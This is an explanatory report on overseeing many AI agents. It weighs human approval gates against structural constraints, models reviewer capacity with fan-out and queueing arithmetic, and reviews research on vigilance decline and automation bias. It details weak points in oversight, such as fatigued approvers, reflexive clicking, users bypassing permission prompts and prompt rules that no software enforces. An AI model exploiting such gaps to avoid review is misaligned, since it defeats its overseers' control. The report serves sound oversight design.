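# Human Approval and Structural Constraints in the Oversight of Many AI Agents

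## Agents, approvals and constraints

Oversight of AI agents means keeping their actions visible to the people responsible for them, so that those people can understand what the agents are doing and step in. An organisation that runs many agents can have people review what the agents propose to do, or it can build the agents' environment so that some actions are impossible. Most arrangements combine the two. People disagree about the right mix for hundreds or thousands of agents, and the dispute depends on a few terms that people tend to use loosely.

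### What an agent is, and where software can stop it

In this report, an *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, planning, acting and reading the results over many steps. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent systems, does not settle on one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, treat the loop as the deciding feature, so a model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent. They divide an agent into a model, a *harness* and a *scaffold*. The model plans. The harness is the software that keeps the loop going by turning the model's output into actions and the results back into input. The scaffold gives the model its particular tools, memory and services.

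An *action* is one step by which an agent interacts with the world outside its own text, such as a command, a payment or a message. The language model can't take actions by itself because it only produces text. Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders forty boxes of gloves. The model produces a structured request naming the ordering tool, a supplier and a quantity. The order is placed only when the harness reads this request and calls the supplier's ordering system. The reply comes back to the model as more text, and the next round begins.

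When an agent makes a request, the harness can carry it out, refuse it and return an error, or hold it until something else happens. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes the limits that working harnesses commonly impose: a maximum number of steps, a ceiling on the cost of each step, and a time limit. Many also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts which files it can change and which networks it can reach. Operators can add checks that run at particular moments, such as when the agent calls a tool or writes a file, and a company can set cost ceilings that no single project can override. A request can also be refused outside the harness. If a database does not accept the agent's key for writing, the write fails even if the harness allows it.

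An *approval gate* is a check by a person, a rule or a model that an action must pass before it takes effect. This definition is broader than the everyday sense, which suggests a human approver.

### Attentional controls and structural constraints

An *attentional control* is a safeguard that works only if a person notices and judges something while the agents run. A *structural constraint*, also called an architectural constraint, is a limit that the system around the agent enforces whatever the agent's model outputs and whether or not anyone is watching. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a software design based on structural constraints. The developer declares in advance what the whole application may do, and separate components enforce that declaration "without relying on any individual agent's self-restraint".

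To tell whether a safeguard is real, it helps to imagine two cases, one in which nobody is watching and one in which the model produces exactly the request it should not. A structural constraint still works in both cases.

The "approve" button combines a structural constraint with an attentional one. The hold is structural because the harness will not place an order until someone clicks, however the model phrases its request. Whether a bad order gets that click depends on the attention of the person reviewing it. If the reviewer has gone home, orders are late but the company is still protected, whereas if the reviewer clicks without reading, the hold delays orders without protecting the company.

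### Who decides, and when

Arguments about oversight often confuse the question of who decides whether an action goes ahead with the question of when that decision is made. A person, a rule or a model can decide, and the decision can be made once at design time or separately for each action at run time. The two questions are easy to confuse because, in the familiar cases, people judge each action individually and software applies fixed rules. But a person who issues a restricted key also makes a human decision, and makes it once, in advance, for every later action.

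| Safeguard | Who decides | When | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A click on "approve" | A person | For each action | Attentional control |
| A read-only credential | A rule that a person set | Once, at design time | Structural constraint |
| A spending cap | A rule that a person set | The limit once; the software compares each payment with it | Structural constraint |
| A written instruction to the agent | The agent's own model | For each action | Neither |
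| A model that reviews actions | The reviewing model | For each action | Mixed |

A read-only credential is the clearest example of a structural constraint. It lets the agent read records, and the database rejects any attempt to change them. A spending cap is slightly more complex because a system has to keep a running total and compare each new payment with the remaining budget. The cap is a structural constraint only if that check happens before the money is spent. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported for the technology outlet VentureBeat that 21% of surveyed enterprises cannot stop runaway agent spending in real time. The survey covered the cost of running agents, not their purchases, but in both cases a cap checked only in the next month's accounts cannot prevent overspending.

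Written instructions are the case people most often get wrong. Suppose the purchasing agent's prompt contains the sentence "Never order from a supplier outside the approved list." The sentence is part of the model's input, where it makes some outputs more likely and others less. It resembles the spending cap because a person wrote it once, at design time, and phrased it as a rule, but no component checks the finished request against it. If the model produces an order to an unlisted supplier anyway, the harness places it.

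This can go wrong in several known ways. Language models lose track of a task over long stretches of text, as Reid and colleagues note, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter what they do. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe an agent's possible actions as a probabilistic range with a long tail, some of it unsafe and hard to foresee. The model also receives other people's words, such as an email from a supplier, as text, just as it receives the company's instruction. Fortune (2026) quoted the remark that agents "are as subject to phishing attacks as people are".

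An instruction becomes a structural constraint when software outside the model enforces it. If the ordering system holds the list of approved suppliers and rejects every other name, an order to an unapproved supplier fails whatever the model outputs. Zhou and colleagues describe permissions this way, as constraints moved out of the prompt and into declared rules that the harness enforces. An instruction that works nearly every time is still worth having, since it takes little effort to write, and some wishes, such as "don't overpay", are hard to turn into a check at all. But the assurance an instruction gives depends on the behaviour of the model it is meant to restrain.

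A second model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it is harder to classify. It can work without a person available, and if every action has to pass it, the agent cannot skip it. But it judges each request individually instead of applying a fixed limit, so a cleverly worded request might get a different verdict from a plain one. Because only the enforcement is structural, automated reviewers need to be treated separately from both people and rules.

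### In the loop and on the loop

*Human in the loop* means that an action waits until a person approves it. Luo and Leon-Garcia build this into their design as a checkpoint, where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other human input. *Human on the loop* means that agents act without waiting while a person watches and can intervene. In the purchasing case, a buyer in the loop approves each order before it goes out, while a buyer on the loop watches orders go out on a screen and can cancel one or halt the agent.

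If the person does nothing, an order in the loop is held up, while an order on the loop goes through with any faults it has. Both arrangements are attentional, because a bad order gets caught only if somebody recognises it as bad.

Working systems can combine having a person in the loop with having one on the loop. Zhou and colleagues find three common patterns: approval before each consequential action; review afterwards, before the agent commits its results or continues; and escalation, where the agent runs freely until a warning sign, such as an irreversible step or sensitive data, makes it stop and ask. Under escalation, the person is on the loop for most actions and in the loop for a few. The level of oversight is also a setting rather than a property of the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has modes that range from fully autonomous execution to compulsory approval of every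 tool call. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, without implying that the agent has a will of its own.

### How many agents organisations run

Anthropic seems to have published the largest figure for agents working at the same time in one organisation. Its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out to measure agent oversight, among other things. Citing that post, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. Automated screening covered every action before it ran, amounting to more than a billion decisions over the month. If those decisions all relate to the same 30,000 agents,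 that is about 45 per agent per hour, day and night. The figures are the company's own, and its use of agents is not typical of other organisations.

Microsoft's count is larger but less informative, because it includes idle agents and a reviewer's workload depends on how many agents are running. *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* (March 2026) reports more than 500,000 agents visible to Microsoft's management software across the company. Together they produce more than 65,000 responses a day, or roughly one response per agent every eight days, so most of them must be idle most of the time.

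Ordinary companies use far fewer agents. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?*, which looks at 2026, reports a survey of 1,050 IT decision-makers by Salesforce and Deloitte. The survey found that the average enterprise with more than a thousand employees uses 12 agents, and projected 20 by 2027. Salesforce sells agents, and respondents may well have counted many running copies of one design as a single agent. These modest numbers are consistent with Reid and colleagues' consultations with Australian industry in mid-2026. Organisations had several agents each but rarely connected them deliberately, with the main exception being coding tools in which one agent assigns parts of a task to others.

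### A purchasing department, and three claims

The following numbers for the company with the purchasing agents are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Each agent watches stock, compares offers and drafts orders freely, but it needs a person's approval to place an order. It asks for approval twice an hour, which is a low rate compared with 45 decisions an hour. A proper review, in which the buyer reads the order and checks the supplier and the price, takes two minutes. Each running agent therefore creates four minutes of reviewing work an hour, and *n* agents create 4*n* minutes.

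The first claim is that human attention limits oversight by review. This means that for any given group of reviewers, there is some number of agents beyond which they can't judge every request properly, so either requests pile up or the judgments get worse. As the number of agents grows, the reviewers in the purchasing department must eventually run out of time. But the claim would still be wrong, or at least misleading, if reviewers usually failed for some other reason, such as requests that lacked the information they needed.

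The second claim is that structural constraints scale where review does not, because the human work of setting and maintaining a constraint grows much more slowly than the number of agents, while the protection it gives on each action stays the same. Reid and colleagues lean towards this view. They expect oversight built around escalation at a human pace to become overloaded when agents work at machine speed, and they want it to shift towards operational guardrails and controls that scale. Companies may be moving in the other direction. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported a VentureBeat survey of organisations with autonomous agents. In August, 56% either let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A change in who answered could account for some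 of this large one-month drop. The drop is also weak evidence about the claim because automated checks are not always structural constraints, but it does suggest that many firms do not yet trust software to make these decisions.

The third claim is that a *fixed approval gate*, whose rule and approving authority stay the same however many agents pass through it, can turn many agents into a *single governance problem*. This means that one rule, checked once and enforced by one authority, gives the same assurance for all the agents together as for each alone. In the purchasing department, a rule good enough for one agent's orders would then be good enough for the combined orders of five hundred. Reid and colleagues treat a single organisation's agents as one tier of governance, because that organisation has reach over all of them. But they also hold that governing many interacting agents is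 different from governing one agent scaled up, since some failures arise only between agents.

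## How many agents one person can supervise

The arithmetic for the purchasing department treated attention as time, with each agent taking up four minutes of a buyer's hour. Researchers who study robots and drones have used this idea since the early 2000s in work on *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and corrects plans while a machine carries them out. For example, an operator might send a drone a new list of targets instead of controlling it manually.

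Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe a person's supervision of a robot as two loops. In the lower loop, the robot senses the world and acts on it. The upper loop connects the robot to the person through a screen and controls. Each additional robot adds an upper loop, but the person can attend to only one at a time and must neglect the other robots meanwhile. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, expects the oversight of software agents to shift similarly, from giving commands to allocating attention.

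### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of agents or robots one person can keep usefully working at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from the observation that a robot performs worse the longer its user ignores it. Their example is a robot that travels in a given compass direction until it meets a tree and stops. Its *neglect time* is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its *interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it going again.

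A full cycle lasts for the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the person is busy only during the interaction. So one robot takes up this fraction of a person's time:

attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If a robot takes up a fifth of someone's time, that person can run five of them. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

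The ratio is the number of other robots a person can serve while the first one runs alone, and the 1 represents the first robot.

In each half-hour, a purchasing agent works unattended for 28 minutes and then needs the buyer for 2, so its fan-out is 28/2 + 1 = 15. The simpler calculation gives the same result, since 15 agents needing four minutes each per hour take up all 60 of the buyer's minutes.

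The buyer could reach the ceiling of fifteen agents only if each agent stopped just as the buyer finished with the previous one and the buyer never looked away. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the instruction. An "approve" button reduces the last step to a click, but a buyer who turns from gloves to printer toner still has to work out what the next agent was buying and why. Olsen and Goodrich think recovering this context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

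Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a machine spends waiting for its operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has lost *situation awareness*, the grasp of what is going on, and hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the buyer takes five minutes on average to notice each request, and does nothing for the other agents in that time, fan-out falls to 28/(2 + 5) + 1 = 5, a third of the earlier figure.

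The queueing part of the formula is rather pessimistic. While one drone queues, the operator is working on another, so the same minute counts as interaction for one and waiting for the other. That may be a fair penalty when the waiting drone is circling near enemy air defences, but it seems harsh when an agent is waiting for approval to order gloves. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as a more conservative upper limit, not a prediction. For an approval gate, it is better to calculate the queue directly.

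### When requests arrive at random

Suppose requests arrive at random moments and one buyer handles them in order of arrival. Queueing theory calls this a single-server queue. *N* agents send 2*N* requests an hour and the buyer can review 30, so the load, meaning the fraction of the buyer's time that the requests fill, is *N*/15. The standard formula for the mean time from request to decision, including the review itself, is:

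mean time to a decision = review time / (1 − load) = 2 / (1 − *N*/15) minutes

With 12 agents, an order takes 10 minutes on average, including the two minutes the buyer spends on it. With 14 agents, the average rises to 30 minutes, even though the buyer still has four free minutes per hour. Requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch up, and a buyer with so little spare time takes very long to clear them.

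The formula assumes that agents send requests independently, that the buyer takes no breaks, and that review times vary widely around two minutes, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean delays would be 6 and 16 minutes instead of 10 and 30. If a price change prompted many agents to order at once, the delays would be longer.

A further assumption is that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones wait, and near the limit this becomes hard to believe. With 14 agents, the formula implies an average of 14 requests waiting or under review, one for every agent in the department. An agent that can't continue without an answer would not be sending more. If each agent stops until it gets its decision, and then works for another 28 minutes on average, the results are quite different:

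| Agents | Mean time to a decision if agents keep sending | Mean time if waiting agents stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| 12 | 10 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| 14 | 30 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 15 | Grows without limit | 7.2 minutes |
| 20 | Grows without limit | 13 minutes |
| 30 | Grows without limit | 32 minutes |

The queue now limits itself, because an agent adds nothing to it while waiting, but the buyer's attention is still scarce. With thirty agents, each one waits 32 minutes in every hour, and the buyer decides about thirty orders an hour, the same number that fifteen perfectly timed agents would produce. The second fifteen agents add almost no purchasing, which a manager who looked only at the length of the queue could easily miss.

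Both versions assume that the buyer reads every order equally well. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the purchasing department, the buyer would pass that level with the eleventh agent.

### What people manage in experiments

The numbers so far come from invented figures, but Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how many robots people could keep moving. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a computer maze, with prizes for the fastest. Each player had 18 simulated robots and directed them by dragging their goals. Each part of the maze stayed dark until a robot visited it. The "simple" robots went straight ahead until they hit something, the "bounce" robots deflected off obstacles, and the "plan" robots could see a short way ahead and find a path. The researchers measured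 fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

| Robot | Dense maze (35% obstacles) | Open maze (22% obstacles) | Dense maze, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Even in the best case, players kept only about half of their robots moving. Fan-out varied eightfold with the robot, the task and the screen, so a single figure for how many agents a person can supervise makes little sense. The figures may also be too high for ordinary work, which is perhaps more like the earlier trials without prizes. In those trials, some paid students made little effort and fan-out was much lower.

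The experiment also showed that Olsen and Wood's first measurements of neglect time were too high. They had timed how long a robot could be left alone before it got stuck, but real users stepped in earlier when they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot. Olsen and Wood switched to *activity time*, how long a robot makes progress after a command, and calculated fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time. A buyer who distrusts an agent might likewise check on it between requests, and the figure of 15 doesn't include time for those checks.

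Drone studies give a similar range. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were. In their own experiment, 12 people, nine of them with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. The computer's help ranged from showing a table of times to arming and firing the weapons automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

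The researchers then put the measured times into the fan-out formulas with and without waiting. Including waiting reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of help. Drones that needed attention without the operator realising accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. The veto mode, a clear case of a person on the loop, still lost 36%. Another version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in fixing the schedule that they lost track of the drones and could not control even four effectively. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other tasks.

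These losses probably affect a buyer on the loop more than one in the loop, because the buyer in the loop is alerted to each order that needs approval.

### Choosing what the person sees

If much of the loss comes from looking at the wrong robot, software might help by choosing the right one. Olsen and Goodrich compare three approaches. The software can show each robot in turn, which takes no effort from the user but may leave an urgent case waiting. It can show all the robots and let the user choose, but choosing takes more effort as the number of robots grows. Or it can rank the robots by need, which works only as well as the ranking. For example, a robot with a broken wheel might stay at the top of the list when it would be best to abandon it.

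In *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), Swamy, Reddy and colleagues trained a model to choose which robot a person should take over. Each of twelve participants first managed four simulated robots in a video-game maze while the model learned which robot that person preferred to control. The participants then managed twelve robots, sometimes choosing for themselves and sometimes letting the model switch them to the robot it ranked highest. The teams did significantly better with the model. In a pilot version that only highlighted the suggested robot, users tended to get confused and preferred automatic switching. When asked whether they had guided the robots successfully, participants gave an average rating of 2.25 out of 7 without the model and 3.92 with it, still just below the midpoint of 4.

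In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea on 100 simulated robots that learned from the help they received. Their best method ranked robots by whether they were stuck, how uncertain they were and how likely they were to get stuck soon. It achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the comparison methods. This figure compares ways of assigning help and doesn't measure how many robots one person can supervise.

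An approval gate benefits less from all this, because the person in these studies could leave most robots alone most of the time, while the buyer has to decide every order. Sorting the orders changes which ones wait, and may save some time on context if similar orders arrive together, but each agent still needs nearly four minutes of the buyer's time an hour. A larger gain requires a lower *escalation share*, the fraction of actions that the gate sends to a person. If the buyer saw only one order in ten, each agent would need two minutes of review every five hours, and fan-out would rise from 15 to 150. The only check on the other nine orders would be the rule or model that let them through.

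### Hiring more reviewers

Employing more people addresses the limit on one person's attention, and it reduces delays more than proportionally. Two buyers who separately supervise 14 agents each take 30 minutes on average to reach a decision. If they share a single queue for all 28 agents, the average falls to about 15.5 minutes, because one buyer can help when the other has several requests waiting.

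However, each buyer can still supervise at most 15 agents. Five hundred agents create 2,000 minutes of review work per hour, which requires at least 34 buyers at any one time, or 48 if each is to be busy for no more than 70% of the hour. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, full-time reviewing costs $2 per agent per hour, and adding more agents does not lower that rate.

Supervising faster agents takes many more people. Anthropic automatically screens about 45 actions an hour for each of 30,000 agents. If people had to judge every one of those actions and spent only five seconds on each, the company would need about 1,900 reviewers working at all times. At two minutes each, it would need 45,000, more than the number of agents. Nobody proposes reviewing all these actions by hand, but the calculation shows how much the number of agents one person can supervise depends on which actions need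 human review.

Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that substantive review is possible only while the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the reviewers' capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. The argument is theoretical, and Naito limits it to fields such as patent examination, where anyone can add to the workload. A company decides for itself how many agents to start, so it can hire reviewers at the same rate if it is willing to pay. The purchasing department would fall behind only if it let the number of agents grow faster than the number of buyers.

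Reducing the need for review may do more than adding reviewers. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) analyses remote supervisors who take control of self-driving cars when merging into traffic could become dangerous. In its mathematical model, cars already on the road adjust their driving to make merging easier, which lowers the supervision requirement by orders of magnitude. Adding cars can then reduce the number of supervisors needed per car. This result depends on the cars cooperating, and the department's agents would need some equivalent, such as a shared list of standard orders that raise no questions.

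Adding reviewers also means that each one sees a smaller share of the orders. With 34 buyers on a shared queue, each sees about 3%. If two agents both order the same year's supply of gloves, each order may look sensible on its own, and the chance that the same buyer reviews both is 1 in 34. The fan-out formulas don't help here because they assume that the robots do independent tasks. Someone could be assigned to watch the totals, but that person would be reading a report instead of reviewing the orders.

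### Agents that work longer on their own

Better agents should need help less often. If the purchasing agent could work unattended for 56 minutes instead of 28 and each review still took two, fan-out would rise from 15 to 29. The maze races support this expectation. In the dense maze, the "plan" robots kept going more than three times as long after each command as the "simple" ones. Olsen and Wood calculated about the same interaction effort for both, so fan-out rose from 1.46 to 5.11.

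But the players only had to tell a robot where to go next. They didn't have to check where it had been. An approver looks back over finished work, and an agent that has worked for twice as long will usually have produced more to check. When unattended time grows by a factor *a* and review time by a factor *b*, fan-out becomes 14 × *a*/*b* + 1. The gain disappears when the two factors are equal, and if review time grows faster, fan-out falls:

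| Unattended work | Review | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 2 minutes | 15 |
| 56 minutes | 2 minutes | 29 |
| 56 minutes | 4 minutes | 15 |
| 56 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 |

Olsen and Goodrich make the same point about instructions. Switching to instructions in formal logic might let a robot run by itself for a long time, but if those instructions take long enough to write, the robot will take up more of its user's attention than before.

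Review time may also have a fixed part and a part that grows with the amount of work. Suppose the buyer spends half a minute of the two-minute review opening the order and recalling the context, and the other minute and a half checking 28 minutes of work. Doubling the unattended time then raises the review to 3.5 minutes and fan-out to 17. With ten times the unattended time, fan-out is 19. It never reaches 20, however long the agents can run, because nearly all of the review is then spent on checking, which takes longer in proportion to the work.

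Even when fan-out stays at 15, longer work can mean slower decisions. With four-minute reviews, the mean time to a decision for 12 agents doubles from 10 minutes to 20 in the queue where agents keep sending requests. Each careless approval also lets through twice as much work.

Fan-out is an incomplete measure here because it counts agents but not how much each one gets done. When Olsen and Wood made their "bounce" robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 because the robots ran into obstacles sooner. But multiplying the number of moving robots by their speed suggests that players got nearly twice as much movement from the fast ones. A company could likewise be better off with eight very productive agents per buyer than with fifteen slow ones.

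The buyer can keep review time from growing by checking something shorter than the orders themselves. A total calculated by the ordering system would be enough for some purposes, and it takes no longer to read for a hundred orders than for ten. The agent's own summary of its orders is just as quick to read, but the buyer is then approving the agent's account of what it did.

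## How well people review when requests accumulate

A buyer who keeps up with the queue can still approve most of the few orders they should reject. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the Second World War in people who watch radar screens, search luggage or run industrial plants. They have found several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Long watches and rare targets

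Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied why radar operators missed signals. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer that jumped around a dial about once a second, like the second hand of a clock, and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. The test typically lasted two hours, but after about half an hour people began to miss noticeably more double jumps. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Radar operators became 10 to 15 percent less efficient after 30 minutes, and Mackworth's findings led the air force to shorten their shifts.

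His test is closest to the work of a buyer on the loop, who has to spot a bad order as it goes by. A buyer in the loop has an easier job in one respect. The order stays on the screen until the buyer decides, so a buyer who approves a bad order has usually had the chance to see it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments, where the signal soon disappears, and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on.

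People who screen images miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one (the *low-prevalence effect*). *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

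Someone may miss a target because they can't tell it from its surroundings, or because they suspect it is there but decide the evidence is too weak to act on. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment, measures these separately. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can distinguish targets from everything else, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found no reliable change in sensitivity when targets were rare, but a large shift in the criterion that made people readier to answer "nothing there".

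An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders are bad, and bad orders look, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious to the buyer than good ones. The buyer rejects any order above a threshold of suspicion. The first threshold in the table is halfway between the averages for good and bad orders, and the second is one standard deviation higher.

| | Halfway threshold | Higher threshold |
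|---|---|---|
| Bad orders approved, out of 10 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Good orders rejected, out of 990 | 157 | 23 |
| All mistakes | 159 | 28 |

With the higher threshold, the buyer lets through three times as many bad orders but makes far fewer mistakes overall. The higher threshold is better unless one bad order does more harm than about 40 wrongly rejected good ones. It is probably better for glove orders, but clearly worse for a command that could delete a company's database. A person reviewing such commands may drift towards the higher threshold anyway, because nearly all the mistakes they notice are needless refusals.

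All of this can happen even when the buyer isn't tired. Better agents could make review worse, since Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts where the difference in how often targets appeared was larger. If the agents improve until only one order in a thousand is bad, the buyer has even less reason to expect a bad one.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Small studies in the meta-analysis tended to report larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every search whether they had been right. People seldom find out at work, so laboratory results may overstate what happens there. Nothing goes wrong after almost every approval, which may feel like confirmation to the approver, but a bad order might not come to light until someone checks the accounts. All these experiments also tested people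 looking at pictures, whereas an approver has to read a command or an order and understand what it would do.

### Trusting the machine

The buyer's task also differs from a luggage search because a machine has already done part of it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on how people behave in this situation.

*Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who has other things to do. It appears in experiments where people do some tasks by hand while automation handles another, and the tasks compete for their attention. *Automation bias* is a tendency to rely on a decision aid even when it is wrong, and it produces two kinds of error. If the purchasing software flags suspicious prices, a buyer who overlooks an absurd price because it wasn't flagged makes an *omission error*.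 A buyer who approves the wrong gloves because the agent recommended them makes a *commission error*.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. So a company can't expect much from telling its buyers to read more carefully or from assigning the job to its most senior staff.

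Complacency seems particularly relevant to approval prompts, which usually interrupt people who are doing something else. A developer running a coding agent, for example, is trying to finish a piece of software.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating industrial plants might expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), Bainbridge uses Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person can watch a source for no more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

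Taking over is also difficult because it requires skill, which people keep up by using it, and a current picture of the plant, which takes time to form. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation. The more the automation does, the less practice and knowledge the operator has when it fails. Similarly, a buyer who has spent two years only approving orders may no longer know what gloves ought to cost.

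### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on approval prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval could not do any damage.

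Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. With this many people, chance alone would probably move the overall figure by no more than about two percentage points.

The drop in refusals from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but the early figure is arguably more worrying. More than four in five testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143, so the accumulation of prompts explains only a small part of the failure in this study. The testers also did much worse than the people in the search experiment, who missed 30% of rare targets. This is probably because people in a search experiment know what they are looking for, whereas nobody had asked the testers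 to look for dangerous commands.

The drop may partly reflect differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the early and late figures therefore come from different people. This matters little if the researchers placed the command at random. But if only testers who reached 50 prompts could receive a late command, the late group would contain more people who clicked through quickly and might have approved the command wherever it appeared. Anthropic does not explain how the researchers chose the position or how many testers were in each group.

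The testers weren't working on their own code, which could bias the result in either direction. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted the project, and they didn't know it well enough to notice what was out of place. A developer at work has more at stake, but also deadlines and perhaps months of habit. Knowing they were being evaluated should, if anything, have made the testers more careful.

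Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because a poor result for people helps the post justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer. By the company's account, that reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. But the company published the basic design and the counts, and an effect this large would be hard to produce by selective reporting alone. A smaller independent study of developers working in their own repositories would probably add more than another thousand paid testers would.

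### What approval rates can and cannot show

According to the same post, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself of how carefully people review. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses those 10 and another 20 that are harmless but unwanted would have the same 97% approval rate as a careless reviewer who refuses 30 unwanted prompts and none of the dangerous ones. The rate would be informative only if someone knew how many prompts deserved refusal. The experiment made this known by planting one that did.

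The comparison with plans is imperfect. A developer usually has opinions about a plan, and rejecting it may only mean "do it another way". Judging whether a shell command is safe takes more specialised knowledge and interrupts the work more often. Still, the 39% figure suggests that the same people will read and disagree when the question is about something they understand and care about.

Many users have responded to permission prompts by turning off some or all of them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 5% had rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allow a programming language's interpreter, which is nearly as broad. Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode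 that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

These choices weaken the approval gate more than careless approvals do. A hold on an action is a structural constraint only if the person it interrupts can't turn it off.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each review leaves less attention for the next, an organisation has to decide which actions to send for review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this choice for 125 actions by a coding agent. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The simulation treats the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. A set of rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically and the rest go to a simulated reviewer, so a lower threshold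 escalates a larger share of actions.

The reviewer's reliability is the chance of catching a dangerous action. It depends on how many actions the reviewer has already had to judge:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − capacity))

*Capacity* here means the number of reviews a person can do before their reliability drops. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, so it is 60% at the 45th review. It reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

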